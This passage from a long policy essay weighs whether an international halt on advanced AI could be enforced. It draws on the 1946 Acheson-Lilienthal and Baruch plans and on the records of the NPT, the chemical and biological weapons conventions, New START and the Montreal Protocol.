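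That number is useful only while people do the research, because a hidden group of chips running a capable model could replace many of the researchers who had obeyed the law. The change has already begun. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes an analysis finding that people working on OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Early action probably does require less intrusion than later action, but 2026 is already later than ideal under MIRI's argument.

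Some early steps toward a halt need little power over individuals. Barnett recommends keeping chip production among a few producers, renting computing power to small customers instead of selling them chips, and building new chips that work only if they report their location. These steps would also help with slowing or steering AI. But a government that could make chips stop working when they failed to report would have power over every foreign company and army that used them, long before anyone had agreed to a treaty.

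### Powers that already exist

Most of the powers a halt would require have some precedent.

| Power | Who has something similar | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent inspectors | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with two at each commercial nuclear plant | Inspectors from a rival state |
| Surprise searches | Police with a warrant, and chemical weapons inspectors in theory | International searches of ordinary businesses |
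| Review before publication | US agencies that can order inventors to keep a patent application secret | Control over a large field that now publishes openly |
| Monitoring work devices | Employers and intelligence agencies | Outside inspectors who oversee the software |
| Reading AI requests | AI companies that look for prohibited uses | Proof for foreign inspectors that nothing escapes the check |
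| Attacks on foreign facilities | Armed forces | A treaty that approves them in advance |

Scher and colleagues say that precedents show such measures are politically possible, not that they would work for AI. For example, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none ever has. The international nuclear inspectorate is also comparatively small, with a little over 700 declared facilities to monitor.

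Enforcing a halt would differ from existing practice mainly by combining in one system powers that separate bodies now hold. A nuclear inspector cannot stop a physicist from publishing, and a patent official cannot send police into a warehouse. Courts and legislatures can also restrain each body separately. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, which would preserve some of this separation. A treaty that kept its inspectors, research censors and armed forces apart would be harder to abuse than one that put them all under its executive council.

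### Technical findings that would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would measure how much better small training runs get each year with a fixed number of operations. Researchers could train models with the methods of 2022, 2024 and 2026 at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, with and without data from larger models. If most of the improvement appeared only in the largest runs, thresholds would stay effective much longer than the simple calculation implies. If a run of 10²² operations improved tenfold a year, a treaty that relied on counting chips would soon stop working.

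Governments could also test their inspectors by having one team hide groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips while another searches for them with realistic legal powers. Reliable detection of 1,000 hidden chips would give a limited treaty another one to two years at the rates above, since a tenfold fall in the number of chips takes 2.1 years at the threefold rate and one year at Ho's. Experts could also try to defeat the monitoring devices inside chips, to test whether the devices would survive an attack by a government. If they would, there would be less need for foreign inspectors on site.

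The case for a limited treaty would be much weaker if thousands of small sites could train a dangerous model over the internet without being noticed. The same is true if a model already available to the public could improve AI with only a few chips, since no threshold on training would stop it. In either case, states that still wanted a halt would have to control people and software as well as large machines. If neither is possible, and research limits slow progress as much as Scher hopes, inspectors could enforce a halt for many years with powers not far beyond those that nuclear regulators and police already use.

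## The 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under one authority

In 1946 the US government asked a group of experts how to stop countries from secretly building atomic bombs. They concluded that inspectors alone could not do it, and proposed an international body that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The United States took a modified version to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union rejected it. The proposal is the closest precedent for putting advanced AI under a single authority.

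### Why the experts rejected inspection

Five expert consultants to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Their leading physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

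The consultants first tried to design an inspection system. But a country making fuel for power stations goes through most of the same steps as a country making bombs. If governments could run mines and reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to check on individual people as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists and probably students worked. The consultants expected this to offend people everywhere, including Americans.

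The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that talented scientists were unlikely to accept the dreary work of inspection. Less capable inspectors would fall behind the people they were inspecting, and might not recognize a factory that used a new method. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would control all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, mine and refine them, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still be licensed to use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and eventually some power stations.

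With this monopoly, inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, a mine run by anybody else would be a "red light", whatever its owner claimed to be doing. Running the plants would also keep the authority's staff among the leading experts in the field. Its engineers could inspect a licensed reactor on the same visit in which they advised its operators.

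The authority would have no army. The UN might post guards at its plants, but the guards could not stop the host country from taking them over. For protection, the authority would spread its plants and stockpiles across several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could respond by seizing theirs. The consultants estimated that the first government would need about a year after the seizure to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. The plan was a joint project with a legal monopoly that national armies would defend, not the world government that Einstein and Russell wanted.

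Two technical assumptions in the Acheson-Lilienthal report turned out to be wrong. The consultants thought uranium was scarce enough to control, but prospectors later found it in places where nobody had expected it in 1946, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. They also relied on "denaturing", which meant adding something to bomb material that made it useless for weapons but still usable as fuel. Less than two weeks after publishing the report, the government had to call scientists together to answer questions about how much safety this gave, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (US State Department, 1946) describes. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, states that denaturing of this kind is not technically possible.

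### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. The Senate trusted Baruch, and he promised its foreign relations committee that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and the plan he presented on 14 June 1946 differed from theirs in important ways.

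In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The UN Charter allowed any of the five permanent members of the Security Council to veto such punishment, but he insisted that none should be able to use the veto to protect a violator. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debates.

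Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed Baruch's proposal to remove the veto on penalties, apparently because they thought it politically unworkable. Removing the veto would also have been less useful than Baruch believed, because the only real penalty for a great power would be war, and the other powers could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore consider the veto "probably strategically worthless". The United States had itself wanted a veto when countries negotiated the UN Charter, because it would not let other governments send American troops to fight.

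Baruch was also more explicit than the consultants about when the United States would disarm. The consultants had left the timing to negotiators, and noted that the country need not stop making bombs when the authority began work. Baruch offered to stop production and dispose of existing bombs, but only once the control system was operating and the punishments were in place, and he gave no date.

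The authority's first task would be to survey the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory long before the United States gave up any bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could abandon the process halfway and lose very little. They present it as a feature of Baruch's plan, but the imbalance was there before Baruch became involved. The consultants had also put raw materials first, and had reassured Americans that the United States would be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed during the transition.

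### Gromyko's counterproposal and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It would have banned atomic bombs and required their owners to destroy them within three months. Governments would then discuss how to share scientific information and check compliance. The Soviet Union acknowledged that nobody could guarantee agreement on a control system afterwards. The United States might therefore have destroyed its bombs and never been able to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

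According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko later told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The international authority | The international authority | Each state |
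| Who runs the uranium mines | The international authority | Depends on the deposit, under the authority's control | Each state |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Left to negotiators | After controls and punishments are working | Within three months |
| Who punishes violators | Left to governments | The Security Council, without a veto | National courts, and the Security Council with a veto |

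On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Under the report, any ban would be part of a comprehensive control treaty, while Gromyko still wanted the ban first, according to a news story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote was not binding, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work. The UN suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

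### Competing explanations of the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

The Soviet Union probably wanted its own bomb whatever the Americans offered. It had sped up its programme after Hiroshima. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. When the Soviet Union made more detailed proposals, it accepted only periodic inspections of declared plants and did little about hidden ones. The dispute over the veto does not explain these limits. Besides wanting a bomb, the Soviet Union may have resisted wider inspections because foreign inspectors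 would have seen how badly the war had damaged the country and where it was easiest to attack.

The United States was reluctant to give up its monopoly. In July 1946, the month of its atomic tests at Bikini, Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world was unable to arm. The country had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, so the bomb was its main counterweight. Some officials also thought they had plenty of time, which gave them little reason to compromise. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build a bomb. The scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant correctly predicted three or four.

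The order of steps was extremely important because the two sides mistrusted each other, and each wanted the other to make itself vulnerable first. The plan that the State Department took to Moscow in December 1945 was more flexible and would have let one stage begin before the previous one was complete.

American politics made it difficult for Truman to be flexible in negotiations. Senators repeatedly asked him to promise that he would release no atomic secrets before safeguards existed, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in early 1946 strengthened their position. Any treaty would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which might have rejected terms generous enough for Stalin to accept. The secrets were worth less than the senators thought, because Soviet spies had already obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb.

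Some historians disagree with parts of this account. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch wanted to protect the United States if the Soviet Union cheated, and to leave room for private business. Shane Maddock, whom they cite, thinks Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. If Maddock is right, the offer the Soviet Union refused was not sincere, and its refusal is much weaker evidence of what it might have accepted.

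Older histories that Wu draws on suggest that better diplomacy might have achieved more. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official, pointed to a 1947 Soviet amendment that would have let the control agency make some decisions by majority vote. The Americans could have explored what this meant but did not. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness, although Baruch had already resigned after the December vote. Joseph Lieberman, later a US senator, suggested that the Soviet Union might have accepted foreign inspectors if the United States had recognized its sphere of influence in Eastern Europe. Wu thinks this cannot be proved or disproved.

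Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right that most versions of the plan would have failed, because Soviet objections to inspectors and foreign ownership were much more fundamental than the dispute over the veto. But calling the failure "overdetermined" seems a little too strong. The United States never offered an early halt to its bomb production, so nobody knows how the Soviet Union would have responded to one.

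### What carries over to AI

The consultants' case against inspection applies fairly well to AI, because inspectors who know less than the developers could easily miss a new training method. MIRI's draft treaty also follows the logic of the red light, perhaps by coincidence, since it would make any large undeclared group of chips illegal regardless of its purpose. But the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs. The mistakes about uranium and denaturing suggest that an AI treaty should not depend on a single technical bottleneck.

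Spreading data centres among several countries would be less reassuring than spreading atomic plants. Under the 1946 plan, other governments would have had about a year to respond if one government seized the plants. If AI progress became very fast, a government that seized a data centre might gain a decisive lead in less than a year. It could also copy a model, which it could not do with a uranium mine.

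Another complication is that private companies now build most advanced AI, whereas governments controlled and funded atomic technology in the 1940s. To run the dangerous work itself, an authority would have to take over some of the world's most valuable businesses or shut down part of what they do. Baruch weakened the plan for international ownership of mines partly to suit private industry, even though the industry barely existed then. AI companies would have far more to lose and would lobby much harder, although governments that really agreed could still overrule them.

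Atomic energy and AI both have civilian and military uses, but in 1946 the civilian benefits of atomic energy were mostly still hoped for, whereas people already use AI throughout the economy. The consultants proposed that one authority monopolize the dangerous activities and license the rest. This would work for AI only if someone could distinguish the dangerous activities from the safe ones. Even for atomic energy, the consultants expected the dividing line to move as the science advanced.

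An AI agreement may be easier to reach because no single state has a monopoly. In 1946 one country had the bomb and another was trying to get it, so any sequence of steps favoured one of them. Today the United States and China both have advanced AI, and neither has ASI. They could stop development at the same time without destroying any weapons, although the leader would still give up more. Zaidi and Dafoe add that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their interests are less directly opposed.

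AI, however, has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical proposals can win serious support when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in crisis. Both conditions held in 1946. Without a visible catastrophe, leaders may find it much harder to justify giving up control of AI. They may also always see value in more capable AI, whereas a country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs.

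Many of Zaidi and Dafoe's other lessons concern how governments make decisions. Technical experts had great influence but could be accused of political naivety. Officials supported international control for very different reasons, some of them cynical, and policy came more from muddle and secrecy than from a grand strategy. Wu similarly finds that the Americans worked hard to establish whether their plan was technically sound but gave little thought to whether the Soviet Union would accept it. People drafting AI treaties in the United States could easily repeat this mistake, and should show their drafts to Chinese experts early.

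### What the failure is evidence of

The authority proposed in 1946 would have had no army, so its failure tested the idea of world government only indirectly. The failure still makes world government look harder to achieve, because states that would not hand over their mines and reactors are even less likely to hand over their armed forces. It provides no evidence about whether the authority would have become tyrannical, because states never created it.

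It is also only one case. Suppose someone in 1945 gave even odds to two theories: that great powers will never accept an authority like this, and that they would accept one serious offer in five. After a single refusal, the probability of the first theory should be

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%.

The starting numbers are invented, but one failure should not change anyone's mind much, especially since relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were deteriorating at the time.

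ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and calls giving it up in arms control "largely symbolic". That description does not fit 1946, when the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners run plants on its territory and the United States would have lost its most important weapon. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the more plausible lesson that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The episode is strong evidence against repeating Baruch's offer, which let the leading country keep its advantage until everyone else had submitted to control, but only weak evidence against an authority whose strongest members would give up their advantages at the same time.

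## What later arms and environmental treaties achieved

Governments have not seriously tried to put a dangerous technology under worldwide ownership since 1946. Instead, they have negotiated treaties that each cover one kind of weapon or pollutant and leave factories and laboratories under national control. These treaties are the best available evidence of how far rivals can restrain one another without a common government.

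| Treaty | What it restricts | Who checks | What happened to violators | How members can change or leave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Nuclear weapons, for all members except five | International inspectors | Sanctions on North Korea, sanctions and bombing in Iran | Almost impossible to amend; three months' notice to leave |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | All biological weapons | Nobody | The Soviet Union paid no penalty | Three months' notice to leave |
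| Montreal Protocol (1989) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Members report their own figures, and scientists measure the air | Aid, with trade restrictions as a threat | A two-thirds majority can tighten limits for everyone; a year's notice to leave |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | All chemical weapons | International inspectors | Syria lost its vote | Members can update the technical lists without a new treaty; 90 days' notice to leave |
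| New START (2011 to 2026) | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Each side inspects the other | Russia stopped inspections, and the United States withheld data in return | One extension of five years, then expiry |

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the IAEA inspects their nuclear plants. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their bombs because they tested one before 1967, but they must pursue disarmament.

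In March 1963, while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but left. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

The treaty does not account for the whole difference. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and the United States also discouraged proliferation by promising to defend its allies and pressing South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, nevertheless credits the treaty with a central role. This is plausible, since a country has less reason to build a bomb if inspectors are checking its neighbours.

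The inspections had a serious flaw at first. Iraq was a member, and the IAEA regularly visited its main nuclear complex, but inspectors checked only whether any declared material was missing. Meanwhile, Iraq worked on enriching uranium in undeclared buildings, some of them in the same complex. Inspectors learned the scale of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

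In response, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it declare much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge factories. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and test dust for traces of uranium or plutonium. About 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but a government with something to hide can refuse it. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would repeat the IAEA's original mistake. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this by letting inspectors search suspected sites too.

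In North Korea the inspectors did detect cheating. In 1992 they analysed samples and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When they asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended this notice a day before it took effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. The deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea left the treaty, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The American government had considered bombing the reactor in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate Seoul. Better inspections would not have helped, because other governments already knew enough to act but were unwilling to accept the risks.

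### How a temporary inequality became permanent

The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide how long to extend it. This gave the states without nuclear weapons some bargaining power, because they could threaten to renew the treaty for only short periods. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. In return, the nuclear states promised to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests and to support a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, and the zone has not been established.

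Any amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needs the consent of all five recognized nuclear states. Members hold a review conference every five years, but the conferences have little power. In May 2026 the third conference in a row failed, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected it. The five nuclear states argued about one another's arsenals but cooperated to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on improving the review process.

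These failures do not end anyone's obligations, and the treaty survived the previous two. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, describes strong support in speeches but weak follow-through. The treaty is also a mild case of the unrepealable rule described earlier, because for more than half a century it has preserved a division between countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not, although its supporters justified this division as a step towards disarmament.

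An AI treaty could create a similar division if it let today's leading countries keep their best models and forbade other countries to catch up. Those other countries should be careful about agreeing to make the treaty permanent in exchange for promises.

### Iran after the bombing

Iran is the most recent case of states using military force to enforce a treaty. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

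Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since then or told them what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about this material for a year and a half. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told them about it in June 2025, but they had to cancel their first visit because the strikes began on the day it was planned, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

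A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By November it had become "a frozen war of rival blockades", according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the US president threatens further attacks. Its envoy to the IAEA argued that blaming Iran for the gap in monitoring reverses cause and effect, the state broadcaster Press TV reports in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The four Western governments reply that nothing technical prevents the inspectors from returning.

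Iran may also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2026 a member of parliament introduced a bill to withdraw, and its supporters argued that membership brought the country only losses (John, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026). Another member said that senior officials had decided against leaving, and that he thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon. *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (Vetogate, 2026) quotes both men. In November a third member called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026).

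The attacks may have delayed an Iranian bomb by years, and nobody can know what Iran would have done without them. But afterwards other governments knew less about Iran's uranium than they had before. Members of MIRI's proposed treaty could face the same problem if they bombed a data centre, since they might never learn whether the owners had copied the model or moved some of the chips. Other governments may also notice that Iran, which stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suffered two bombing campaigns, while North Korea left, built nuclear weapons and has not been attacked.

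### American and Russian arsenals

The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972. They could count missile silos from satellites, so at first they needed no inspectors. A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the world's stock of warheads has since fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000. Treaties were not the only cause of this decline, since both countries also scrapped thousands of weapons voluntarily as the Cold War ended.

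New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year and received regular data on the other's forces. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty allowed a single extension, which the two countries had already used, and it expired in February 2026.

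Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. In July, before that period ended, a Russian ambassador said the Americans were not yet talking about having more warheads, but had confirmed that they could quickly load stored ones onto existing missiles (Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*). By late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

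On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. They agreed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms negotiations. China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

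New START shows that rivals can accept inspections of their most important weapons. It also shows how much an agreement between equals depends on both wanting it to continue. An expiry date prevents a bad rule from lasting forever, but it let this useful one lapse when the two governments were barely speaking. China's position suggests that a country that is still catching up has little reason to accept limits.

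### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of them believed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson at first found this explanation plausible, but he later helped to prove that the anthrax came from the laboratory. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its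 leading scientists defected in 1989.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. It also argued that inspectors might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Diplomats were still discussing how to strengthen the convention in December 2026, when the UN secretary-general warned that AI could make biological weapons a much greater threat (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*).

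The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stronger. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks military sites and ordinary chemical plants. By July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including newly invented ones. Members can also update the list of chemicals that inspectors look for, as they did after the 2018 attack on a former Russian spy in England with the nerve agent Novichok.

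If a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) demands a surprise inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. MIRI's draft agreement on AI instead requires its council to approve an inspection first. The OPCW's rule clearly makes it harder for a powerful country to block an inspection of itself. But no member has ever demanded one, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite retaliation.

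Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but secretly kept some, and its forces continued to use sarin and chlorine. Members took away its vote in 2021, after those attacks had happened. Even so, the inspectors removed most of a large arsenal in the middle of a civil war.

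The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate and the Biological Weapons Convention does not, but the weapons themselves also differ. A chemical arsenal useful in a major war weighs thousands of tonnes, while a small vial can hold enough dangerous bacteria to regrow a stock that has been destroyed. An inspectorate alone might therefore not have made the Biological Weapons Convention work as well as the chemical one.

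### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these treaties. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that companies used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Every country has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the restricted chemicals.

It helped that the Montreal Protocol was in each large country's own interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that its limits would cost Americans $21 billion over several decades, while the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. Countries rarely have such a strong reason to restrict themselves regardless of what others do.

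Substitutes kept the cost of giving up CFCs low. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had been researching alternatives and supported international limits from 1986. A global ban would create a market for its new products and prevent foreign competitors from selling the old ones. At first the Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As substitutes improved, members tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996. Poorer countries had longer to comply, and a fund paid their extra costs.

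Trade measures dealt with countries that might have stayed outside and sold CFCs to everyone else. Members stopped trading these chemicals with non-members, and later restricted products such as refrigerators that contained them. A simple model shows why this was effective. Suppose that staying outside saves a country *c*, but costs it *t* in lost trade if all other countries have joined. If the lost trade is proportional to the share *m* of the world market inside the treaty, the country gains by joining when

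m > c ÷ t.

If *c* is 2 and *t* is 5, joining is worthwhile once members make up 40% of the market. Each new member then raises *m* and increases the losses of countries that stay out. But if *c* is larger than *t*, trade measures are never enough to make the country join, even if everyone else has.

The Montreal Protocol has had violators too. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the phase-out deadline, and other members responded with a new timetable and money to close its factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government took action, and emissions fell again. The scientists could detect the rise without anyone's permission because CFCs from any factory eventually mix into the air everywhere.

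### Why high compliance can mislead

States prefer to sign treaties that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. In a 1996 paper, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that compliance is often high only because the treaty demands little change. Many NPT members never wanted nuclear weapons, and many armies had concluded that chemical weapons were of little use against troops with gas masks.

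An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 100 countries, 20 want a certain weapon. The other 80 all sign a treaty against it, and so do 10 of the 20. The treaty persuades 4 of those 10 to give up on the weapon, and the other 6 cheat.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 90 | 10 |
| Have the weapon | 6 | 10 |
| Share with the weapon | 7% | 100% |

Compliance is 93%, but the treaty reduced the share of members that built the weapon only from 11% to 7%, because just 10 of the 90 members would have built it without the treaty. Comparing members with non-members would wrongly suggest a reduction from 100% to 7%. The four countries it stopped could still matter a great deal.

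Researchers can partly correct for this selection problem. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to in 2016 and still found that joining the NPT made countries less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. A treaty can also change what governments want, since a country may be willing to give up a weapon only if its rival does too. The record of these treaties is therefore still useful evidence, though the selection problem weakens it.

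Signatures from countries with no prospect of building ASI would be very weak evidence that an AI treaty works. The useful evidence would be a country that wanted to build ASI and was able to, but stopped.

### How well the precedents fit AI

Robinson and Üzümcü (September 2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the OPCW while it was removing Syria's chemical weapons. Koh and Walton (September 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts in response to AI companies' warnings in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*.

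The history supports the claim that hostile governments can agree on rules and inspect one another. There is much less evidence that they could enforce a complete halt, because the results of treaties have ranged from the recovery of the ozone layer to the search for Iran's missing uranium.

A columnist for Meer is more sceptical, writing that countries have been much better at making pacts than at keeping them. He asked ChatGPT whether the world needs a regime to control AI, and it raised a common objection to the nuclear comparison: enriching uranium requires unusual materials and large plants, whereas AI depends on chips, software and mathematics that have enormous civilian value and are already widespread. ChatGPT therefore favoured international rules for the most dangerous capabilities over an authority over all AI.

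Nuclear inspections and New START are reasonable models for monitoring the largest training runs, which are hard to hide. Research on algorithms is more like biology, since it needs little equipment and the same work has peaceful uses. Copying a trained model is even easier than growing bacteria. If dangerous AI comes to depend less on huge training runs, the Biological Weapons Convention, which failed worst of these treaties, will become the more relevant precedent.

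The Montreal Protocol is a poor model for AI in most respects. No AI company has a substitute that it would rather sell than more capable general models. Specialized systems for medicine or engineering might replace some of what ASI promises, but not the military advantage. Violations would also be harder to detect, because nothing would carry evidence of them to laboratories around the world as the atmosphere does with banned chemicals. Trade measures would work better, since most countries would lose a great deal without access to advanced chips, but they would put much less pressure on the United States. A government that expected ASI to give it a decisive strategic advantage would also have a *c* larger than any loss of trade.

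In one respect, AI is easier to govern than nuclear weapons were. The columnist suggests that countries might have controlled the bomb much more easily if they had agreed not to build it. Unless somebody builds ASI first, a ban would not have to make an exception for existing owners, as the NPT does for five states.

The most important difference between these treaties and one on ASI is how many violations each could have before it failed. The IAEA's board has found only six NPT members in breach of their inspection agreements (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), about 3% of the membership, and only North Korea went on to build a bomb. This is a good record for a nuclear treaty. The ozone layer can also withstand a few years of illegal emissions, and Syria's chemical attacks were terrible but did not endanger other continents. If an uncontrolled ASI could kill everyone, a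 treaty that stopped every country except one from building it would have failed.

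## Whether the United States and China would agree

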